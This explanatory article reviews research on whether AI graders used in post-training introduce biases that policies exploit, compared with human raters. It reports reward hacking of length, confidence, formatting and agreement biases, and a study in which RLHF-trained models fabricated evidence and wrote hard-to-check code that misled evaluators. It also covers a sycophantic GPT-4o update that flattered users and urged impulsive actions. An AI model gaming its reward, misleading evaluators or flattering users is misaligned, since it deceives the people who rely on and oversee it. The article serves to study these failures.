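# Whether AI feedback removes the exploitable biases of human raters or introduces new ones

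## What changes when an AI model replaces human raters?

A large language model learns much of its behavior in post-training, the stage after it learns to predict text, when developers reward some of its answers over others. At first, developers mostly paid people to read two answers and pick the better one. Now they often use another language model, which is cheaper and faster. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, and training pushes a model towards whatever its judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. The question is which mistakes disappear when an AI model takes over the judging, which stay, and which are new.

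A human rater is a person whose scores or choices developers use to train or test a model. An AI grader is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater; papers also call it an LLM judge or an AI labeler. The policy is the model being trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward based on human judgments. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI grader's judgments instead, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this source of feedback as the key difference between the two.

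### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop for producing a model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. The main parts of that loop are still in use.

1. The developer draws a prompt, here a Reddit post.
2. The current policy writes summaries of it, and earlier policies and human authors supply others for comparison.
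3. A rater reads two summaries and chooses the better one.
4. The developer trains a reward model, which learns from the accumulated choices to predict the score a rater's judgment would imply.
5. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable.

The reward model is there because people are slow. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons, while a single reinforcement learning run went through a million summaries. To turn choices into scores they relied on a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

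P(A beats B) = exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

A gap of zero is a coin toss. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps fit the choices in the data.

A reward model never fits its raters' judgments perfectly, so the reward contains errors that no rater made. Stiennon and colleagues found that when a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of their reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. They also trained policies against an early reward model to varying degrees. Raters found that light training improved the summaries but heavy training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

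Some developers skip step 4. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to adjust the policy directly on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method is designed to reach the same optimum, so a bias in the comparisons matters there too.

### Where the AI grader enters

The simplest substitution is to let an AI model do the choosing in step 3 and leave the rest unchanged. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave an off-the-shelf language model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2", so a label can be soft, such as 60 to 40. Because the order of the candidates affects these models' choices, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on the AI labels as they would have on human ones. They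 estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. People still picked the labelling model, wrote its instructions, chose any worked examples it saw, and ranked the answers of the finished policies.

Lee and colleagues also tried having the AI grader score each new answer directly, from 1 to 10, during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each, and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They tried this because a reward model trained on the initial policy's answers becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem, along with the errors a reward model makes in imitating the grader. But the policy is now trained directly against the AI grader and can learn to exploit its flaws, and developers no longer have a finished set of labels to check before training begins. People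 choose only the grader, the wording of its instructions and the prompts.

Written criteria can guide an AI grader under either arrangement. A constitution is a list of principles that developers choose, leaving the grader to work out what they imply for each answer. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, used one to generate preference labels. A rubric is a narrower checklist of criteria for grading answers to a particular prompt or kind of prompt. People can write these criteria themselves, but they often have a model do it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose the criteria and a second OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, to decide whether each answer met them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another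 to judge answers, then used the pair as the reward for a third model.

Humans can end up with quite a small role. *Rubricon* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts, with rewards based on AI-generated rubrics. For the final test on 500 other prompts, the researchers used rubrics written by experts, but the same AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored the answers in both training and testing. If that model wrongly credits some way of phrasing an answer, it will probably do so in both stages, and the experts' criteria would not reveal the error.

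AI graders are now common in published post-training research. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how researchers build preference data, describes a shift from human judgment to AI judges, mainly to reduce cost and variability between raters. In mathematics and programming, developers can often compute the reward with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that they turn to rubrics and AI judges as they extend this style of training to medicine, science and open-ended writing. Both papers cover published methods, so they do not establish how much human judgment goes into any particular commercial model.

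*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI rater's blind spots pass into the reward. Under RLHF the reward is a simplified version of human values, whereas under RLAIF it is a simplified version of another model's approximation of those values. How much the blind spots matter depends on what training does with them.

### Why a small error in the reward grows

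The usual training objective is the reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance:

policy(answer) = reference policy(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / β) / Z

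Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward. A small β means the penalty is weak and the factor rises steeply.

A slight but consistent bias in raters' judgments can become a habit in the trained policy. Suppose that raters, faced with two equally good summaries, choose the one with a certain mannerism 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. Stiennon and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.05 in their main runs. At the optimum, the odds of the mannerism would then be exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, times what they were in the reference policy. If it appeared in 10% of summaries before training, it would appear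 in about 86% afterwards. With β at 0.2, the figure would be about 23%. These numbers are illustrations rather than predictions, because real training runs only approximate the optimum and the quality of the summaries also affects what the policy learns.

Scattered errors, by contrast, give the policy no feature to exploit. Suppose that raters pick the wrong answer of a pair 30% of the time, regardless of the answers' features. A pair on which careful judges would always choose A then appears in the data as 70 to 30. The reward gap is smaller than it should be, but A still gets the higher reward.

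*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states the condition exactly. When training pressure is light, the change in how often a feature appears is roughly 1/β times the covariance between the feature and the reward, measured over the reference policy's answers. (The paper uses β for the inverse quantity.) For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with and without it, where p is the share of reference answers that have it. Random error leaves the expected gap at zero. If the reference policy never shows the feature, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify, however highly the grader would have rewarded it.

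One test of the prediction used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 sampled answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed received the higher average reward. A model then wrote several answers to each question, and the one with the highest reward was kept. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others.

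### Why a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit

Averages hide this, and a made-up case helps. Three human raters vote on whether an answer is right. Each errs 30% of the time, independently of the other two. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The panel's majority vote has an error rate of 21.6%. A single AI grader that always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, but judges everything else correctly, might err on only 10% of cases. It would be much more accurate than the panel. A developer would need nine human raters as unreliable as those on the panel to bring the majority's error rate (9.9%) below the AI grader's.

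Adding human raters to a panel reduces its error, which falls to 16.3% with just five raters. Running the AI grader again doesn't reduce its error, because it gives the same rating each time.

The larger difference between the human panel and the AI grader appears once a policy trains against them. The panel rewards a wrong answer 21.6% of the time, however the policy words it, and a right answer 78.4% of the time, so the policy's best strategy is to be right. The AI grader always rewards wrong answers of the kind it favours, just as it always rewards right ones. If those wrong answers are easier to produce than right ones, as they probably are on hard questions, the policy has an incentive to produce them. If it ends up producing nothing else, the same grader's error rate will rise from 10% to 100%, because the 10% figure reflected the mix of answers before training changed it.

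An exploitable bias is a systematic grading error that a policy can trigger to gain reward without giving a better answer. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence of whether it has such a bias. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all the error rates in the studies they survey were measured on fixed sets.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how random and systematic grading errors affect training. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check correctly, and planted errors in the program's verdicts. Moderate random error mostly slowed learning and had little effect on the final result. Rejecting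 correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the grader accepted near misses, nearly every answer was earning reward by about step 50, and learning stalled.

The harm from a flawed grader can depend heavily on which word it wrongly rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with a correct grader solved 85.6% of the sums at the first attempt. The figure levelled off at 64.3% with a grader that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". Egashira and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model put "Certainly" in front of ordinary working, but "python" led it to write code it could not run and then invent the output. Accuracy collapsed in the "python" run even though the grader wrongly accepted very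 few answers at the start. The model did not exploit another trigger, which worked only half the time.

These graders were programs with artificial faults, so the experiment shows what a systematic error can do in training, but not how common such errors are in AI graders. Random error can also harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. In the same study, a different model collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions.

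The made-up case also makes human raters look better than they are, because it assumes that they err independently. Real raters read the same instructions and share many of the same tastes, and a majority vote doesn't remove the errors they share. Data from Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough check. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If the disagreements had been independent, the majority should have reached about 81%. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to err on the same pairs, though some of those pairs may have had no clear winner, since the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the comparisons where they checked. Most pairs in that project got only one label, so any averaging happened inside the reward model, which smooths out the quirks of individual raters and keeps what they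 have in common.

Raters in an earlier OpenAI project shared a preference for summaries that copied sentences from the source. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the resulting model wrote summaries that the raters thought good and the researchers thought fairly poor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper on that project, warns against testing a model with the same pool of people who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting the oddities of their labelling. The warning applies equally to an AI grader that scores both the training and the test.

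Replacing human raters with an AI model makes errors more regular. Human raters make some mistakes individually and share others, while a single AI grader applies any biases it has to every answer it scores, and it can score more answers than any group of people could. Those biases can affect some types of prompt more than others. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that AI labels agreed closely with human preference on some categories of prompt but had marked deficiencies on others, mostly because the labelling model struggled to tell which answer was more helpful. Adding more AI graders restores some of the independence of a human panel only if they err on different cases, and according to one result in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

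## Which weaknesses of human raters do trained models exploit?

Training can exploit the errors that raters share. Researchers have concentrated on raters' tendency to favour answers that are long, sound confident, agree with the user, or argue persuasively. Showing that a model exploits one of these biases requires evidence that raters reward the feature even when it doesn't improve the answer, and that training on their judgments makes the feature more common. Many studies have good evidence for one of these claims and little for the other. Most date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones, so they are a better guide to how the biases work than to how large the effects are now.

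### Length

Human raters slightly prefer longer answers. In WebGPT, a collection of 19,600 comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *A Long Way to Go*). Some of that preference is reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters' quality scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

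Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the WebGPT comparisons, and it turned this mild preference for longer answers into a much stronger one. The model agreed with people's preferences only 61.5% of the time. Yet across sets of eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

Tracking the reward model's confidence in each training comparison suggests why. It stayed close to undecided on most of them. When it was confident, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and when it was confident but wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern in the data to learn, and the reward model learned little else.

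Training a policy against this reward model increased the average length of its answers from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or part of one). To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores at the same length, and the rest came from moving into longer bands. The 2% is a rough estimate, because the answers had become so much longer that few bands contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which held the average to 120 tokens, better scores at the same length accounted for 15% of the gain.

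A further experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length of 156 tokens. AI judges simulating human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the human-derived reward. Taken at face value, this means almost all the benefit of human feedback on this dataset came from length, though the judges may have a length bias of their own.

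Rewarding the policy for length changed more than the length of its answers, which averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from padding and towards more descriptive answers.

Their results on two other datasets suggest that length bias does not come from human raters alone. In a set of technical questions where the preferences came from users' upvotes, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. It won 63.1% of the time in a set of conversations with no human labels, where a model had been told to write good and bad answers and the instruction served as the label.

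The length bias was hard to remove. A direct penalty on length stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well on the technical questions. The policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted people's choices 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

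Human raters have a small length bias, but training amplifies it by a large amount, and much of that amplification happens in the reward model. Replacing the raters with an AI grader would not remove this step if the developer still trained a reward model on the grader's choices.

### Confidence

Confident wording makes raters worse at finding mistakes. Hosking and colleagues had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, some to sound authoritative and others to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

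| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither point explains why the crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the more assertive answers.

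A separate group of crowdworkers scored each answer's overall quality, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or better answers may come across as more assertive. Factual errors take raters more work to find than refusals, and in another part of the study they lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did.

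This study's evidence that training amplifies assertiveness is much weaker. At the same quality score, raters found Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had gone through RLHF, more assertive than Cohere's Command. But the companies had not trained the models in comparable ways, and Cohere had also used preference scores. The researchers call the result preliminary.

These results don't show whether raters reward confidence or penalize uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined this question in four public preference datasets. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), contrary to what the researchers had expected. Expressions of uncertainty were also more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers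 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

The raters disliked expressions of doubt but had no special liking for certainty. Their dislike may be partly justified, because people and models often hedge when they know less, and these counts do not adjust for accuracy.

The differences in the data are small, but a reward model trained on the same datasets showed large ones. Zhou and colleagues had it score only the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the raters showed. Sentence fragments are unlike full answers, so the exact scores should be read with caution.

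The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models: one trained only to predict text, one also trained on example answers, and one that had gone through RLHF. The first two hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models available in 2023 to state how sure they were, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

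When a model stops hedging, people take its answers as confident, even if it doesn't add emphatic language. In a trivia game about obscure capital cities, participants saw the beginning of an AI system's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of both the emphatic and the plain openings, but on only about 10% of the hedged ones.

Overconfident answers can also affect people's decisions after the overconfidence stops. In a longer version of the game, one group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the remaining 30 rounds, the confidence of the wording matched the accuracy of the answers, and this group made the right decision 86% of the time. Another group, which had seen five correct answers worded with needless doubt, did so 98% of the time. The researchers recruited only 25 people for each group, so the size of the gap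 is uncertain.

### Agreement

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its origin in the helpfulness part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The paper described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater chose. With the other features held equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

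Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. It covers the same Anthropic data, the Community Alignment dataset, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers to their prompt. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

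This newer work makes it hard to argue that human preferences teach flattery on all questions. The preference data may still be harmful, because a small average bias can hide a strong bias on particular questions. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement with a mistaken user on only a minority of questions, but users who asked those questions did not benefit from the models favouring correction on others.

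The weaknesses also depend on who gives the feedback. A paid rater usually follows written instructions and has no personal stake in the answer. A user who clicks a thumbs-up is rating, without instructions, an answer to their own question, which may concern their plans or relationships. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a second study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their dealings with other people. Training on such users' ratings rewards the model for pleasing them.

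On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in early May that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

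OpenAI's standard evaluations of the sycophantic update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. If users' approval was part of the problem, the live test was a poor way to detect it because it also relied on users' approval.

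OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought each might have contributed, so the episode was not a controlled experiment. It is also stronger evidence about user ratings than about paid annotation. Training on user feedback can produce more targeted manipulation too, which a later section covers.

### Persuasion

A developer can count words, hedges and instances of agreement. It is harder to measure whether a model has become better at making wrong answers look right, because the people measuring it may be fooled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using tasks with known correct answers and asking people to judge a model's work before and after training.

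The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

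The researchers used 250 questions for each task. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments. The researchers had dropped recruits who did badly in a practice round, including people who agreed blindly with the model's arguments.

The reading task used two policies, one trained with a reward model built on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming task had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so its reward imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with the human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another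 (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved of the outputs more often. The table also gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
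|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Even before RLHF, evaluators accepted more than 40% of the model's wrong reading answers and nearly 30% of its wrong programs. RLHF raised these false-positive rates by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming. In the first reading case, evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options, which is worse than random guessing.

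Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in evaluators' errors. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every case, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

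The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Both the starting and trained reading models made up evidence. The starting model's made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model sometimes argued for one answer before choosing the other. The trained model was more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found this code harder to read, so they relied on tests, which it tended to pass. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four of their tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

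As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards, so how misleading the models became after reinforcement learning depended on what the reward measured.

### Faults in the persuasion experiment

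Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check whether an answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded convincing.

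The code also cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and for about 86–88% of examples it judged that they did not. When the critics re-ran the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. If the policy can't work out the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the policy little except how to argue.

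The critics then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup.

To find out which change mattered, the critics made one further run with the newer model and the reasoning step, but again with some stories missing or shortened. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reproduced the original experiment. That decline seems to have depended on the older model or the way it answered, and the critics did not test which.

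The original study's first author told the critics that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. The critics reply that those judges had other information to help them, and that the paper never mentioned the choice. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But the appendix also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the list as shorthand.

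Given this criticism, the reading results cannot show how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They do show, more narrowly, that a policy learned to persuade a grader that had no access to the evidence, and that its arguments then persuaded people who had the passage and three minutes to consult it. Real raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, but a developer would normally give the policy the text it is asked about.

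Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They question how much it happens in ordinary training on annotators' judgments. They re-ran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, not the one with the other reward model, which produced the largest rise in false positives, though the story was missing from that version too.

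They also did not repeat the training on programming. The original code for that training cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

They did not repeat the human study either. They reported higher accuracy, which doesn't show how convincing the remaining mistakes are. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and people might find those easier or harder to spot than before. Finding out would require another study with human evaluators.

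## Do AI graders share the human preference for length, confidence and agreement?

AI graders prefer longer answers, as people do, and often more strongly. Both can mark an answer down for expressing doubt, but some AI graders do so even when shown the correct answer, which people given the same task did not do. In a direct comparison, AI graders chose the more agreeable reply far more often than people did.

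To learn whether an AI grader removes a bias, researchers have to show it the same answers that people judged. Many studies test only AI graders, so they can show that a bias exists but not whether it is larger or smaller than the human bias it would replace.

### Length

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Six answers were about 100 words long and six were about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing severity, and two contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. They checked every answer by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

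Pairing every version with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. A pool of 377 crowdworkers judged them, as did GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. The study then converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

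expected score of A = 1 / [1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)]

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how many points a correct 100-word answer lost after each change.

| Change to the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | −121 | −133 | −386 | −268 |
| Several major factual errors | −66 | −270 | −621 | −341 |
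| Grammatical mistakes | −76 | −54 | −711 | −416 |

By the formula, the full-length correct answer would score 67% against the half-length one with crowdworkers as graders, 68% with experts, 82% with Claude-1 and 90% with GPT-4. These figures don't establish whether people or AI graders have the worse length bias, because the AI graders reacted strongly to every flaw, while people declared more ties, which kept their ratings close together.

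For training, the trade-off between length and correctness matters more. Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating nearly twice as much as adding several major errors did. Halving lowered the rating about half as much as the errors did among the experts, 60% as much with GPT-4 and 80% as much with Claude-1. Crowdworkers rated the long answer with several major errors (1,025) above the short correct one (970). GPT-4 did not, but it rated a long answer with several minor errors (1,206) above the short correct one (1,096). The experts rated those two almost equally, though their ratings are rough because the sample was small.

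Some of the preference for longer answers is fair, since the shorter answers contained less detail and the AI graders were told to consider detail. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer (1,158) well above the long one with several minor errors (993). Crowdworkers who were asked the same question still preferred the long one.

Changing the grader can change other preferences too, as the last row of the table shows. People hardly minded grammatical mistakes, but GPT-4 penalized them more than major factual errors.

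### Padding

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from content. They had GPT-4o lengthen an answer while changing nothing else, then shorten the result again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, to help cancel out any traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

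People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for four reward models. Three general-purpose models acting as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people in their choices, and length was one of the two features on which they differed most.

The human result seems to conflict with WebGPT, where people slightly preferred longer answers. Those answers came from ordinary use, so a longer one could contain more information, whereas the newer test added words that were meant to add none. People may like longer answers mainly because they tend to be more informative, and dislike padding. However, in the paper's example, the rewriting also made the longer answer stiffer and more technical, so people may have been rejecting the prose rather than the length.

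If AI graders are worse than people at telling information from padding, replacing the raters makes padding more profitable for a policy.

### Formatting

Both people and models favor lists. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared structured and unstructured versions of the same answers, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

For other kinds of formatting, the evidence on people is less direct. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting in answers that people or GPT-4 had already judged. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. In about 170,000 judgments by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Winning answers were 20% longer than losing ones in the human data and 36% longer in GPT-4's. But people and GPT-4 judged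 different answers from different models, so the gap between them could partly reflect the answers each had to choose from.

A further test removed that problem for GPT-4 but had no human participants. For each kind of formatting, the researchers took 200 answers that used it, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25% and the one with emojis 86.75%. An unbiased grader would have chosen the formatted version about half the time.

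### Adjusting for length

GPT-4's judgments in that count came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often an AI grader prefers their answers to those of a reference model. A developer could climb the ranking by making a model wordier. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, introduced by Dubois and colleagues in 2024, estimates what each model's win rate would be if its answers were the same length as the reference model's. It fits a statistical model that predicts the grader's choices partly from the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero.

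Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is 0.41 on the log-odds scale used to fit the length term. If the length term contributes 0.30 of that, removing it leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used a related adjustment to measure other tastes without mixing them up with length. For each feature they fitted

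P(A wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + bD + cx))]

where D is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature than answer B and 0 if it shows less, and x is the standardized difference in word count. The number c absorbs the effect of length. The researchers then switched D from 0 to 1 for every pair, left x alone, and averaged the change in A's predicted chance of winning.

Both methods correct the measurement but don't change the grader. They also don't distinguish useful length from padding, so if longer answers contain more useful information, the adjustment removes some of the credit for it. Adjusting for word count also doesn't correct for a preference for bold text, which adds no words.

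### Confidence

*Relying on the Unreliable* found that people rating answers in ordinary preference data choose hedged answers less often than plain ones, and Hosking and colleagues showed that crowdworkers report fewer errors in assertive text. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) seems to contradict these findings, because it concludes that AI graders penalize expressions of uncertainty but people do not.

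The study started with 2,000 answers to factual questions, each of which humans had judged correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases of certainty to one version of each answer and phrases of doubt to another, without changing the substance, and human annotators cleaned up the results. Five AI graders then received the question, a reference answer and one version, and marked that version correct or incorrect.

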